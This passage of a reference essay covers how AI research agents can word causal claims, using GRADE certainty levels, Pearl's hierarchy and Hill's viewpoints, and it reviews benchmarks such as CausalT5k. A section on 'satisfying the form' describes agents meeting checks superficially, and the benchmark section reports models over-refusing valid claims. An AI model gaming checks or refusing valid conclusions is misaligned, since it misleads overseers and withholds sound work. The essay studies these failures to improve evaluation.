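They can also make an agent too cautious. Smokers died of coronary thrombosis at most twice as often as non-smokers. That ratio does not exceed the threshold of 2, so on that evidence alone an agent could write only that smoking "may increase" such deaths. A dose-response gradient could raise the rating to moderate, but reviewers have to judge whether confounding explains the gradient. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but the cause was smoking, because heavier smokers also drank more coffee. Core GRADE says not to raise the rating if reviewers suspect this kind of confounding.

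### From the rating to the sentence

Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, provide wording for each combination of certainty and effect size. These are the main options for a treatment that lowers a risk:

| Certainty | Large effect | Moderate effect | Small but important effect | Trivial or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | results in a large reduction | reduces | reduces slightly | results in little to no difference |
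| Moderate | probably results in a large reduction | probably reduces | probably reduces slightly | probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | may result in a large reduction | may reduce | may reduce slightly | may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain |

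The best estimate determines the size of the effect to report, and the width of the interval affects only the certainty. Suppose a treatment improves quality of life by 1.5 points, where 1 point matters to patients, but the interval runs from −1.2 to 4.2 and the certainty is low. Under GRADE, the correct wording is that the treatment "may increase" quality of life, although many authors would report "no effect" because the result is not statistically significant. Had the vitamin D agent followed the same rule, it would not have presented a wide interval as evidence of no correlation.

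Reviewers should also judge the size of an effect from absolute numbers. If 20 in 1,000 people would otherwise have a hip fracture, a risk ratio of 0.84 means 3 fewer per 1,000, which most people would call a small effect. If 200 in 1,000 would have one, the same ratio means 32 fewer. By the same reasoning, reviewers of the five supplement trials might well add "slightly" to their sentence.

These rules make GRADE the closest of the three schemes to a behavioral specification for text. Once reviewers have settled the certainty of the evidence and the size of the effect, GRADE allows only a few sentences, and someone with no medical training can check whether an agent used one of them. GRADEpro, the official software, already generates an editable sentence from these two inputs. Santesso and colleagues warn that applying the wording automatically could make the text monotonous, but that would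 matter little to an agent's readers.

Other researchers already follow the wording as a rule. Pacheco, Rêgo and colleagues (2026) used it to summarise 102 systematic reviews in *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*. They found no high-certainty evidence for any condition, so they did not use a plain "reduces" for any cannabis product. Where the reviews had not rated certainty, they reported only the statistical difference, and an agent could do the same.

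The evidence for the wording is thinner. Santesso and colleagues asked 110 people, 72% of them specialists in the methods of reviews or guidelines, which sentences were acceptable. The survey did not test how patients or journalists understand those sentences. The researchers had planned to revise any wording that more than 40% of people rejected. They dropped "appears" after 50% rejected it, but kept "the evidence suggests", which 57% rejected. An agent should probably stick to "may" for low certainty. Even then, a reader could easily miss the difference between "probably reduces" and "reduces", since the choice of verb had little effect on most people in the Tylenol experiment.

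### Confidence in a causal claim is still about a causal claim

Every sentence in the table is about the effect of an intervention. "May reduce" makes the same claim as "reduces", with less confidence. An agent that treats "is associated with" as a weaker form of "reduces" confuses the kind of claim with the confidence in it. For questions about prediction, Santesso and colleagues change the verb but keep the qualifier, as in "age may be associated with hip fractures".

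The table's sentence for the original supplement study is that the evidence is very uncertain about the supplement's effect on heart attacks. That sentence leaves out what the study found, so the agent should also report the two percentages.

GRADE has no wording for claims about mechanisms, and none of the Working Group's eight reasons for changing a rating is that the mechanism is known. After Semmelweis introduced disinfection, the death rate fell to 0.11 times its earlier level. If reviewers had been satisfied that nothing else explained a fall this large, they could have raised the certainty by two levels, to high, decades before germ theory.

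Reviewers do use knowledge of mechanisms when they judge indirectness. Before the CAST trial, reviewers who used flecainide's effect on extra heartbeats to answer a question about deaths would have had to lower the rating by an amount that depended on how well they thought they understood the link between the two. An agent could use GRADE to rate the evidence that the supplement lowers inflammation and the evidence that it prevents heart attacks, and to choose a verb for each claim. But GRADE has no rule for when the agent can say that the supplement prevents heart attacks by lowering inflammation.

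GRADE also has no standard wording for a claim about one person, such as "the supplement saved this person", because its ratings concern effects in groups. Its starting levels of certainty suit medicine, where the usual choices are trials and observational studies. An agent that studies a neural network or a particle simulator can intervene directly, and its results may have no risk ratio to compare with GRADE's thresholds of 2 and 5. The GRADE Working Group discourages modified versions and expects anyone claiming to use GRADE to base the ratings on systematic reviews. An agent that borrows GRADE's verbs for its own analysis of one dataset should therefore not say that it used GRADE.

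### Whether observational evidence starts too low

GRADE starts a careful cohort study with well-measured confounders at the same certainty level as a careless one, two levels below any randomised trial. Critics find this unfair to good observational research. Guyatt and colleagues defend the low start by arguing that some confounding can remain after any adjustment.

Guyatt and colleagues make an exception when the outcome almost never happens without the treatment. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000 within 30 days. The study had no comparison group, but hardly anyone's bowel perforates spontaneously in a given month. Guyatt and colleagues consider these estimates as trustworthy as those from rigorous trials. An agent could therefore warn, without citing a trial, that colonoscopies cause perforations.

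ROBINS-I, a tool for assessing risk of bias in non-randomised studies, is a more general answer to the critics. Reviewers list the likely confounders, answer detailed questions in seven areas and rate the risk in each as low, moderate, serious or critical. Because this process assesses confounding directly, reviewers who use ROBINS-I start observational evidence at high certainty and lower the rating for the problems they find.

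The change usually makes less difference than it seems. Guyatt and colleagues say the final ratings should match those from the ordinary method. A good cohort study would start at high and typically lose two levels because some confounding probably remains, ending at low. The four supplement cohorts would lose three and end at very low. ROBINS-I matters more when confounding is unlikely for a specific reason, such as the Vienna hospital's assignment of women by day of arrival. With ROBINS-I, reviewers could keep the rating for a comparison of its two clinics near the top even if the difference in deaths were modest. If they started from low, they would need a large effect or a gradient to raise the rating.

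Guyatt and colleagues also cite studies in which review teams found ROBINS-I slow, misunderstood its questions and often applied it incorrectly. An agent could work through the questions quickly, but it might combine the two methods by starting at low and then subtracting levels for confounding that the low start already accounts for. GRADEpro's *GRADEing outcomes step-by-step* prevents this by setting the starting level at low "unless ROBINS-I is applied". Official bodies also set different starting levels. In *Assessing certainty of evidence*, from Australia's health research council (NHMRC), non-randomised trials start at high and only observational studies start at low. A specification has to fix the starting level, because a difference of one level is enough to change the verb.

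### What software can rate

Researchers have tried to automate GRADE ratings in two ways. Some train or program software to work out the ratings from a review's contents, while others have people judge the studies and software apply the rules.

Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) took the first approach in *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*. They trained a model called EvidenceGRADEr on 13,440 bodies of evidence from 2,252 Cochrane reviews and compared its output with the reviewers' ratings. Their measure, F1, combines the share of the model's flags that were correct with the share of real problems it flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The table compares the full model with a version given no text from the reviews, and with a trivial program that always flags risk of bias and imprecision and nothing else.

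| Reason to lower the rating | Full model | Model without text | Trivial program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Imprecision | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Indirectness | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Publication bias | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Inconsistency | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0 |

The trivial program scores nearly as well as the model on risk of bias and imprecision, because reviewers cite these two problems so often. The text also included the reviews' abstracts and conclusions, which can reveal what the reviewers thought of the evidence. For the overall rating, the full model scored about 0.5 on the four levels. It reached 0.74 when Šuster and colleagues merged them into two, high or moderate against low or very low. But merging high with moderate removes the distinction between "reduces" and "probably reduces".

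URSE, the tool in *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025), replaces some of the judgements with quantities that software can look up. For example, it assesses imprecision by the number of participants and inconsistency by a standard statistic for how much studies disagree. On 115 Cochrane reviews, it was 97% accurate on imprecision and 90% on inconsistency, but only 73% on risk of bias. Its overall ratings matched the human ones 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44, which implies that about 34% agreement would be expected by chance. Its developers concluded that full automation was not appropriate.

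Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, automated less of the process. Reviewers rated the risk of bias and indirectness of every study, and software applied decision rules to these ratings and to measures of disagreement between studies. The software's overall rating matched the reviewers' consensus in all 292 treatment comparisons with a single study and in 96% of the other 82.

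These figures overstate how well the software would match independent experts, because the reviewers saw its suggested rating before confirming or changing it. The single-study cases were also easy, since one study can't be inconsistent with others. But an older tool, which combined people's answers to a checklist, also agreed fairly well with experts (kappa 0.69). Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues (2026) report that figure in their review of 47 studies, *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*. They warn against ranking such tools by their scores, because researchers tested them on different material with different measures.

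The contrast is still informative because the tools had different jobs. Subtracting two levels from high certainty is trivial once someone has decided that the flawed trials dominate and the interval is too wide. It is harder to decide whether unconcealed allocation mattered in these trials, or whether results in younger patients apply to older ones. Language models may be able to make some of these judgments. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found that the model agreed with human reviewers more often than some human reviewers agree with one another.

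Researchers are also turning more of the judgements into rules. Sousa‐Pinto, Bognanni and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision*, analysed 8,703 Cochrane meta-analyses (which statistically combine the results of several studies) to find a way to separate imprecision from inconsistency, since both widen the confidence interval. They suggest calculating the interval twice, first as if every study measured the same effect and then allowing the effect to vary between studies. The number of thresholds the first interval crosses indicates imprecision, and any extra thresholds the second crosses indicate inconsistency. In one comparison of metformin with the contraceptive pill, both intervals ran from a trivial effect on body mass index to a moderate one, crossing two thresholds each, so the problem was imprecision alone.

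Someone has to set the threshold between a trivial and a small effect before software can count how many thresholds a confidence interval crosses. *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists this among the choices a reviewer has to specify before an AI system can produce a trustworthy rating. The others include the source of the baseline risk, the statistical model, the subgroups to examine and the cut-off at which flawed studies dominate.

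The Working Group is building a similar tool of its own, GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes a first version that applies decision rules drawn from official guidance, under human oversight. The developers are still testing the rules and the interface, have not yet sought the group's formal approval, and plan to add generative AI later. An agent could already propose the thresholds and cut-offs, provided it printed them next to its conclusion. A reader of the five supplement trials could then see that the verb changes from "probably reduces" to "may reduce" for anyone who thinks the supplement is worth taking only if it prevents at least 5 heart attacks per 1,000 people.

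## Can the schemes be combined into a specification?

Pearl's hierarchy sorts causal questions but has no wording for the answers. GRADE has the wording but covers only the effects of interventions. Hill's viewpoints suggest what to check but set no pass mark. An obvious idea is to use the hierarchy to identify the type of claim, Hill's viewpoints to question it and GRADE to choose the verb. The case for doing so has four premises:

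1. A reader can tell what type of claim a sentence makes from its wording.
2. Someone can state in advance what evidence each type needs.
3. Different judges will agree on whether that evidence is present.
4. An agent that follows the resulting rule reaches better conclusions than one that relies on unaided judgement.

The first two premises survive in a weaker form and the third survives in part. Hardly anyone has tested the fourth.

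### Telling what type of claim it is

Chang and Chang list verbal signs for each level of Pearl's hierarchy, such as "is associated with" for association, "if we do" for intervention and "would have, had we" for counterfactuals. They apply these to the argument that schools should fund music lessons to raise maths scores, because students who take lessons score higher. "Score higher" expresses an association, "to raise" implies an effect, and "should" adds a recommendation that also depends on costs and alternatives. They accept the association if the data support it and reject the recommendation as it stands. They reach no conclusion about the effect but name evidence that would help, such as assigning lessons at random or comparing siblings.

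A claim's wording often doesn't make clear whether it is causal. "Risk factor" and "linked to" can express either an association or a cause. "Consider taking the supplement" contains no causal verb, but the advice makes sense only if the supplement works. Software that searched for causal verbs would miss many of the causal claims in an agent's text.

However, the agent writes its own sentences, so it can declare the type of claim first and then choose words that fit. A checker then only has to compare the sentence with the declaration. The rule can also treat all advice as claiming an effect, whatever verb it uses. When another author's sentence is ambiguous, the agent can report the study's design and numbers instead. The premise is therefore reasonable for text written under the rule, though not for text in general.

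### Stating the evidence in advance

Once someone has drawn a causal diagram and listed the available data, the do-calculus determines whether the data identify the effect. *Evidence-based AI* (Luechtefeld and Hartung, 2026), a proposal for agents in toxicology, builds on this idea. One of its pass-or-fail checks is "no causal claims without model".

That check shows that the agent has a diagram, but not that the diagram is right. In the supplement study, an agent could draw the arrow from exercise to the supplement or from the supplement to exercise. Both diagrams would pass, although one implies that the supplement has no effect and the other implies that it prevents 240 heart attacks among 10,000 people. Chang and Chang admit that their own design has the same limit, since an agent that invents its evidence can pass every check.

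A specification would do better to state what the evidence must achieve than to list acceptable study designs. A list that required a trial would rule out the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, and one that accepted any adjusted cohort study would admit many confounded results. For a claim about an effect, the agent must give a good reason to think that the groups would have fared alike without the treatment, or that the difference is too large for any plausible confounder to explain. Random assignment provides such a reason, and adjustment for a well-defended list of confounders can too. A developer can write this requirement in advance, but someone still has to judge whether the reason is good.

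### Agreeing on whether the evidence is there

Experts who follow the same procedure often make that judgement differently. A fixed cut-off, such as 55%, ensures that two reviewers agree on whether flawed trials dominate only if they already agree on which trials are flawed. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a program that flags risk of bias in every review will give the same answer each time it is run, even for reviews where the risk is low.

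Some disagreement over a specification's ratings is acceptable if readers can find its source. Suppose an agent writes that it lowered its rating by one level because staff in three trials could see the next patient's assignment. A reader who thinks this didn't matter can restore the level and see which verb the new rating supports. Readers can't do that if the agent gives only a general impression of the evidence. Chang and Chang would also measure how often software and people classify claims the same way. They accept in advance that low agreement would undermine their whole design, because the later checks would be testing the wrong claims.

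### Whether following the rule helps

Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, disputes a premise similar to the fourth. The paper is about AI systems that review scientific papers by looking for signs of rigour, such as preregistration (publishing the analysis plan beforehand) or results that survive changes to the analysis. Hullman argues that nobody has shown that these signs identify good science in general. A result that holds across many datasets may reflect a flaw the datasets share. Agreement among 90% of reasonable analyses does not make a claim 90% likely to be true, because the analyses are not a random sample of anything.

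Filters can also reject good ideas before they mature. Copernicus's model of the solar system was at first less accurate than the Earth-centred one, so a filter for accuracy would have favoured the wrong theory.

This objection also applies to Hill's viewpoints and GRADE, but a rule about assertions does less damage than a filter on ideas. Copernicus could have published his model under such a rule, as long as he did not claim that it already fitted the observations better. Hullman accepts AI checks on whether a paper is what it claims to be, such as whether its citations exist and its code reproduces its numbers. Checking that a stated association appears in the data is similar.

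Choosing between "reduces" and "may reduce", however, means judging how credible the claim is. For that, Hullman advises stating what each sign is supposed to show and under what assumptions. A large risk ratio, for instance, supports causation only if no plausible confounder is strong enough to produce it.

Most of the evidence that written procedures help agents concerns skills such as running an analysis, rather than judging how much to conclude from it. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026), for example, reports that instruction files built from scientific code, documentation and papers improved agents' performance on benchmarks and real research workflows.

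### An illustrative specification

The table below is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has tested it.

| Claim type | Minimum evidence | Permitted wording | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | An estimate with its uncertainty, and the study design | "Among the people studied, takers had fewer heart attacks" | "These data are too few to show whether the two go together" |
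| Effect of an intervention | A reason to think the groups would otherwise have fared alike, or that confounding could not explain the difference, plus a certainty rating | High: "reduces". Moderate: "probably reduces". Low: "may reduce" | "The evidence is very uncertain", plus the association, the main rival explanation and a study that would test it |
| Mechanism | Evidence of an effect at each step, and a test of whether blocking a step removes the benefit | "Works partly by lowering inflammation", qualified to match the weakest step | "One untested explanation is that it lowers inflammation" |
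| Counterfactual about one person | An estimated effect, and any further assumptions | A probability, or a range of probabilities | "This evidence cannot show whether it saved this person" |
| Recommendation | Ratings for benefits and harms, and a statement of whose values decide | "Worth taking for people who want to avoid even a small risk" | The ratings, leaving the decision to the user |
| Hypothesis | None, but the agent must state a prediction that could fail | "Hypothesis:" or "One untested explanation is" | "No known observation would test this idea" |

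The table takes association, intervention and counterfactual from Pearl's levels, and its verbs for effects from GRADE. Mechanisms and hypotheses have their own rows because agents often write about them and neither scheme has a rule for wording them. Recommendations have their own row because they depend on values as well as evidence. GRADE words them separately from effects, with "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for weak ones. An agent using the table instead states whom the advice suits, because it often doesn't know what its readers value.

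Before rating an effect, the agent answers questions based on Hill's viewpoints:

- Did the supposed cause come first?
- Which confounder is most likely, and could it produce the whole association?
- Do studies with different weaknesses agree?
- Do the groups also differ on an outcome that the treatment should not affect?
- If risk changes with the dose, would the rival explanation predict that too?
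- What happened when people stopped or started the exposure?
- Does the result conflict with a well-established mechanism?

The answers are written explanations without points. They inform GRADE's reasons for raising or lowering the rating, and each problem should count only once. Chang and Chang have a similar rule. If a formal causal test has already dealt with a question, its answer stands and the same defect does not lower the score again.

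### Applying it to the supplement

With only the four counts from the supplement study, the agent could write:

> Among 10,000 people observed, 2.8% of those who took the supplement had heart attacks, against 5.2% of those who did not. The evidence is very uncertain about whether the supplement prevents heart attacks. People who take it may exercise more, which could explain the whole difference. Records of exercise from before people started taking it would help, and a randomised trial would help more.

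Now suppose the researchers had recorded exercise before anyone started the supplement. Among people with the same exercise habits, takers and non-takers have the same risk. The adjusted risk ratio is 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.79 to 1.27. At an average risk of 4%, that interval is equivalent to between 8 fewer and 11 more people with heart attacks per 1,000.

If the smallest difference that matters is 5 per 1,000, the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. The certainty starts at low because the study is observational, and drops to very low because the estimate is imprecise. The agent should write that exercise accounts for the difference between takers and non-takers, but the study is too small to rule out an effect that matters. Without the rule, the agent could easily have written that the supplement does not work.

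If nobody knows whether exercise or the supplement came first, the agent has to report what follows in each case.

The final addition to the example is a flawless trial of 20,000 people with the same result as the five trials rated earlier, a heart attack risk of 3.2% with the supplement and 4% with a placebo. That is 8 fewer heart attacks per 1,000 people, which counts against both models of the supplement, because one predicted no effect and the other predicted 24 fewer. A modest benefit, combined with healthier habits among people who choose the supplement, would fit all the data.

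The interval of 3 to 12 fewer includes the threshold, which is still 5 per 1,000, so the agent lowers the rating from high to moderate and writes "probably reduces". A threshold of zero would have allowed "reduces", so the specification should require the agent to set its threshold before it sees the results.

The trial still doesn't justify saying that the supplement prevented a heart attack in a particular participant. For someone who took it and had no heart attack, the probability that it prevented one is between about 0.8% and 4.1%. The claim about inflammation also remains a hypothesis, because nobody measured inflammation.

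### Hypotheses can go beyond the evidence

A rule that stopped agents from guessing would make them useless for research. Semmelweis had to guess that matter from corpses caused childbed fever before he could know what to test.

The research agent in *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps guesses and conclusions apart. It stores hypotheses, experiments, findings and claims as separate items, with links showing which experiment tested which hypothesis. The agent is instructed to give a mechanism, a prediction and a result that would count against each hypothesis, and not to describe a predicted result as an observed one.

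Fa and Culjak propose a stricter rule that counts everything short of an experiment as a hypothesis, but this is too broad for the supplement study. The difference between 2.8% and 5.2% is an observation, and calling it a hypothesis would hide the one thing the study established.

The wording also has to distinguish a hypothesis from a weakly supported finding. Under GRADE, "may reduce" means someone has rated a body of evidence as low certainty. If agents also used "may reduce" for ideas nobody had tested, readers couldn't tell the two apart. Agents should therefore label a hypothesis within the sentence that states it, because people copy sentences into abstracts and headlines without their headings.

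### Where experiments are cheap or impossible

An agent that writes "may reduce" in a medical report usually can't run the trial that would settle the matter, but an agent doing machine learning research often can run the experiment it needs. If it suspects that a new training method improves a model, it can train one model with the method and one without. If that takes an hour, the agent should run the experiment rather than write "may improve", and the minimum evidence should be higher. Fa and Culjak make a related point about software, where running a program against its tests quickly eliminates wrong versions. Reanalysing a medical dataset doesn't eliminate wrong theories in the same way.

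Experiments that are easy to run have their own kinds of error, which GRADE's questions about patients don't clearly reveal. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of instruction files for research agents. One file includes the line "3 mice with 100 cells each is n = 3". The sample size is three because cells from one mouse are not independent. Similarly, one model trained with a new method and tested on 10,000 questions is a single trial of the method. The questions measure that model's performance precisely, but not how much the result would vary with retraining. A specification for machine learning should cover repeated training runs, test questions that leaked into the training data, and whether the older method was tuned as carefully as the new one.

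Astronomers have the opposite difficulty, since they cannot add or remove a planet. Nearly all their evidence would start at a rating of "low" under GRADE, yet some of their causal claims are among the most secure in science. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and observers found Neptune within about one degree of that position. Precise predictions from a well-tested theory supported the causal claim, as a trial would in medicine.

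The same reasoning failed when Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found Vulcan, and in 1915 Einstein explained the irregularity with a new theory of gravity. An agent following a specification for astronomy could have correctly called each planet a hypothesis until someone observed it.

The minimum evidence therefore has to vary by field. An instruction file in the same library, which Public Agent Wiki's *scientific-critical-thinking skill (K-Dense scientific-agent-skills)* reproduces, partly allows for this. For basic science, it replaces the usual ranking of study designs with converging lines of evidence, understanding of mechanisms, reproducible experiments and established theory. But it doesn't specify how much of each an agent needs before it can write "causes".

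### Satisfying the form

An agent can meet every requirement in a specification without assessing the evidence properly. It can name an implausible rival explanation and refute it, or justify a risk-of-bias rating with a quotation that has little to do with bias. Luechtefeld and Hartung want at least 90% of risk-of-bias judgements to come with a reason and a supporting passage, but they also warn that treating these judgements as a checkbox often leads to overconfidence. The risk of superficial compliance grows if developers reward agents for passing the checks.

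Even when a system checks its claims before writing, the finished paper can contain many claims that aren't traceable to its research. EviGraph begins writing only when every claim it has kept is linked to a finding, an experiment and a hypothesis. Ren and colleagues tested it on 45 machine-learning research tasks and had a language model extract the claims from the resulting papers. Only 37.85% of those claims were traceable to the research the agent had done, compared with 27% for the better of two rival systems.

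Part of the shortfall comes from how it was measured. Ren and colleagues point out that the extracted claims include broad or implicit statements that are hard to trace to any experiment, so the true share may be higher. But the agent can also add unchecked claims while writing the paper. A specification should therefore apply to the finished text, including the title, as well as to the agent's internal records.

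Chang and Chang suggest a test that is harder to pass through superficial compliance. The tester removes the decisive evidence and checks whether the agent's verdict changes, then restores it, rephrases the persuasive language and checks whether the verdict stays the same. If an agent still writes "probably reduces" after the tester removes a decisive trial from its files, it was not relying on that trial.

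### What existing proposals require and what their authors tested

Researchers have proposed several systems that cover parts of such a specification. *DoAtlas-1*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), comes closest to a specification that runs by itself. It stores 1,445 estimates from 754 medical studies, each with its population, comparison, outcome, time period and measure. Users state the type of question they are asking, such as what effect a drug has or how much of that effect goes through a particular mechanism. If the database has no suitable estimate, the system returns a warning instead of a number.

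| Proposal | What it requires | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE, by Chang and Chang | A record of each claim's type, evidence and gaps before the agent acts on it | None |
| Falsification-first standard, by Fa and Culjak | The best attempt to refute each claim, published with the claim | A demonstration of the problem, using opposite instructions and one survey |
| EviGraph, by Ren and colleagues | A chain from hypothesis to experiment to finding to claim | Quality of the research, and whether claims and numbers matched the agent's records |
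| DoAtlas-1, by Li and colleagues | A matching published estimate before the system gives a number | Accuracy of the stored estimates, and comparison with a separate cohort |
| Toxicology proposal, by Luechtefeld and Hartung | Nine specialised agents and 14 checks, with "unable to conclude" as an allowed answer | None |
| Instruction files, by Kassis and colleagues | Written procedures, including GRADE and Hill's viewpoints, which the agent reads when a task calls for them | Length of the files and similarity of their descriptions |

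DoAtlas-1 copies estimates well. Three epidemiologists checked 200 of them and found that 98.5% kept their original meaning. The system also answered 80.5% of test questions, but this figure seems to reflect the test's design, since about one in five questions was unanswerable.

The larger problem is that the formal rule for answering a question about an intervention requires a matching estimate, but not a study that identified the effect. An association from a cohort could therefore be labelled as the result of an intervention. Li and colleagues compared the stored effects with data from a separate cohort, and every effect they could compare had the same direction in both. But the second cohort is also observational, so it could share the first one's confounders. Their example of a counterfactual question, about switching from normal to short sleep, is answered with an average effect across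 a population, which in Pearl's terms only answers a question about intervention.

TRACE puts more emphasis on what the agent should do when evidence is missing. In an invented flood rescue, a forecast gives a boat route a 92% chance of success, but the conditions differ from those in which the forecasting model is reliable. The recorded decision is to hold the boat back and request a drone to inspect the route. A research agent could similarly ask for exercise records before drafting a conclusion from the supplement data.

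The toxicology proposal divides the work among agents that frame the question, search, screen studies, extract data, judge bias, combine results, draw causal diagrams, assess uncertainty and turn evidence into recommendations. It separates the strength of the evidence from the decision to act, as Hill wanted. People remain responsible for the final decisions.

The falsification-first standard requires a serious attempt to prove the claim wrong, which the others mostly leave to the agent's discretion. Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, an agent system that designs a series of statistical tests for a hypothesis while limiting false positives. It performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time. But it tests hypotheses against existing databases, so it may not detect a confounder that nobody recorded. An agent may also choose easy tests for its own claims. Fa and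 Culjak suggest that journals require a runnable copy of each analysis, so that reviewers can have their own agents try to break it.

The instruction files are the easiest of the six to adopt, since an agent only has to read them. The critical thinking file includes GRADE's reasons for changing a rating, Hill's nine viewpoints, and the question of whether a claim is causal, associational or descriptive. But it leaves out GRADE's table of verbs, so the agent has to work out how a rating should affect the wording. The file also includes a rule that establishing causation requires cause and effect to correlate, which would be wrong for a drug that saves as many people as it kills, because the death rates with and without it would be the same. Kassis and colleagues did not measure whether agents follow the steps in their files or whether the files improve research.

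None of these proposals has shown that its rules lead agents to better causal conclusions. Kassis and colleagues describe the kind of experiment that could show this. Researchers would change only the instructions and keep the agent, tools and tasks the same. They would score the answers against published standards, because an agent scored against the instructions could do well by repeating them. The tasks would also have to be hard enough that agents often failed without help.

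Past medical reversals would make good tasks. An agent could be given the evidence on flecainide as it stood before the CAST trial, with the drug's name disguised, and be asked whether the drug prevents deaths. The test would also need measures that turned out to work, such as disinfecting hands in Vienna, or an agent that endorsed nothing would get a perfect score.

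## Testing whether a model refuses for the right reason

A model that declines to endorse a causal claim may have found a flaw in the evidence, or it may turn down nearly every claim it sees. *Informed refusal* means declining to endorse a claim while naming the specific threat to it and the evidence that would settle it. Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalT5k*, call this "Wise Refusal" and set three conditions for it:

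- The answer names the threat, such as confounding or a biased sample.
- It states the missing information that would settle the question.
- It declines to endorse the claim until someone supplies that information.

In one story, golfers who use a particular brand of ball seem to score better, but they also have more experience and train harder. An informed refusal to credit the ball would include experience as a rival explanation and a question about whether anyone had compared equally skilled players or handed out the balls at random. The reply "more research is needed" also avoids crediting the ball, but it is generic caution that a model could write about any claim without reading the story.

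Suppose a golf club had instead assigned the balls by lottery to several hundred players. A model that still attributed the difference to experience would be over-refusing. A model that can't follow the statistics might decline to draw a causal conclusion in both versions. Its refusal in the first version would be right by luck, but it couldn't identify what evidence was missing.

Giving a model both versions is a better test than giving it either one alone. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) caution in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* that a model's written reasoning is not direct evidence of the process behind its answer. If the model credits the ball only in the lottery version, the evidence probably determined its answer. If it declines to credit the ball in both versions and mentions experience each time, experience probably did not determine its answer.

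### Why the test needs valid claims

On a test with 90 invalid claims and 10 valid ones, a program that always prints "no" will score 90%. With 50 of each, it will score 50%, the same as a program that always prints "yes" or, on average, one that tosses a coin. With equal numbers, the test also measures how often a model accepts invalid claims about as precisely as how often it rejects valid ones.

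A single score can't distinguish a model that rejects too much from one that accepts too much, so the test needs to report both the share of valid claims the model accepts and the share of invalid claims it rejects. A program that always prints "no" gets 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

Earlier benchmarks mostly counted correct answers. CLadder has about 10,000 questions covering Pearl's three levels, with answers calculated from structural causal models. Corr2Cause has about 400,000 questions on inferring causal direction from correlations. Geng and colleagues point out that neither benchmark scores refusals or labels the trap that led to a wrong answer.

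### How CausalT5k works

CausalT5k has 5,147 cases from ten fields, including medicine, history and sport. Each case is a short story followed by a causal claim. The story contains either one of ten traps or one of eight designs that Geng and colleagues consider valid. The table lists the traps and designs, but its order does not pair them with each other.

| Traps | Valid designs |
|---|---|
| Selection bias: the sample is unrepresentative | Randomised trial |
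| Survivorship bias: only the successes are visible | Natural experiment: outside events assign the treatment as if at random |
| Healthy user bias: people who choose the treatment also look after themselves in other ways | Lottery among applicants |
| Regression to the mean: extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones | Ablation: researchers remove one part and keep the rest fixed |
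| Ecological fallacy: a pattern among groups may not hold for individuals | Mechanism plus dose: a known pathway, and more exposure brings more effect |
| Base rate neglect: the argument ignores how common something was to begin with | Instrumental variable: something that affects the outcome only through the treatment |
| Confounding | Difference-in-differences: two groups followed parallel trends until one was treated |
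| Simpson's paradox: an overall trend reverses within subgroups | Regression discontinuity: people just above a cutoff get the treatment and people just below do not |
| Reverse causation | |
| Post hoc fallacy: one event merely followed another | |

About 120 contributors wrote roughly 920 initial cases, which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked. Language models then used the best cases as patterns for new stories with the same causal structure, bringing the total to 7,609. The team removed 1,458 near-duplicates, and reviewers looked for faults in the rest. Only cases that scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality remained. By the end, the annotators agreed with one another well beyond chance (kappa 0.87).

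Of the cases, 688 are about association, 3,218 about intervention and 1,241 about counterfactuals. The counterfactual cases allow a third answer, "conditional", for stories that don't contain enough information to settle the claim.

In one test case, the evidence is that countries where people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates, and the claim is that eating more chocolate raises a country's output of laureates. National wealth is a confounder, because rich countries can afford both more chocolate and more research. To get full marks, an answer would have to name national wealth, ask whether the association holds among equally rich countries, and decline the claim. GPT-4o met the first condition but failed the third. After being shown the confounder, it agreed that wealth drives both but concluded that the evidence "weakly supports a positive relationship".

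Geng and colleagues give partial credit for naming the threat alone, or for naming it and asking the right question. They do not report how often any model met all three conditions, or how often one asked for the right missing information. Their published results cover parts of the problem, using subsets of 100 to 1,360 cases. Newer models have replaced all the ones they tested, including the most recent, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results are now more useful for judging the tests than for choosing a model.

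### Valid claims rejected

The first subset has 100 cases, half valid and half invalid. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, reports identical figures from CausalT3, a 454-case subset of CausalT5k. But Chang calls one of the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Geng and colleagues call it Claude Sonnet 4.5, so at least one label must be wrong.

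| Model | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet (4.5 or 3.5) | 60% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 96% |

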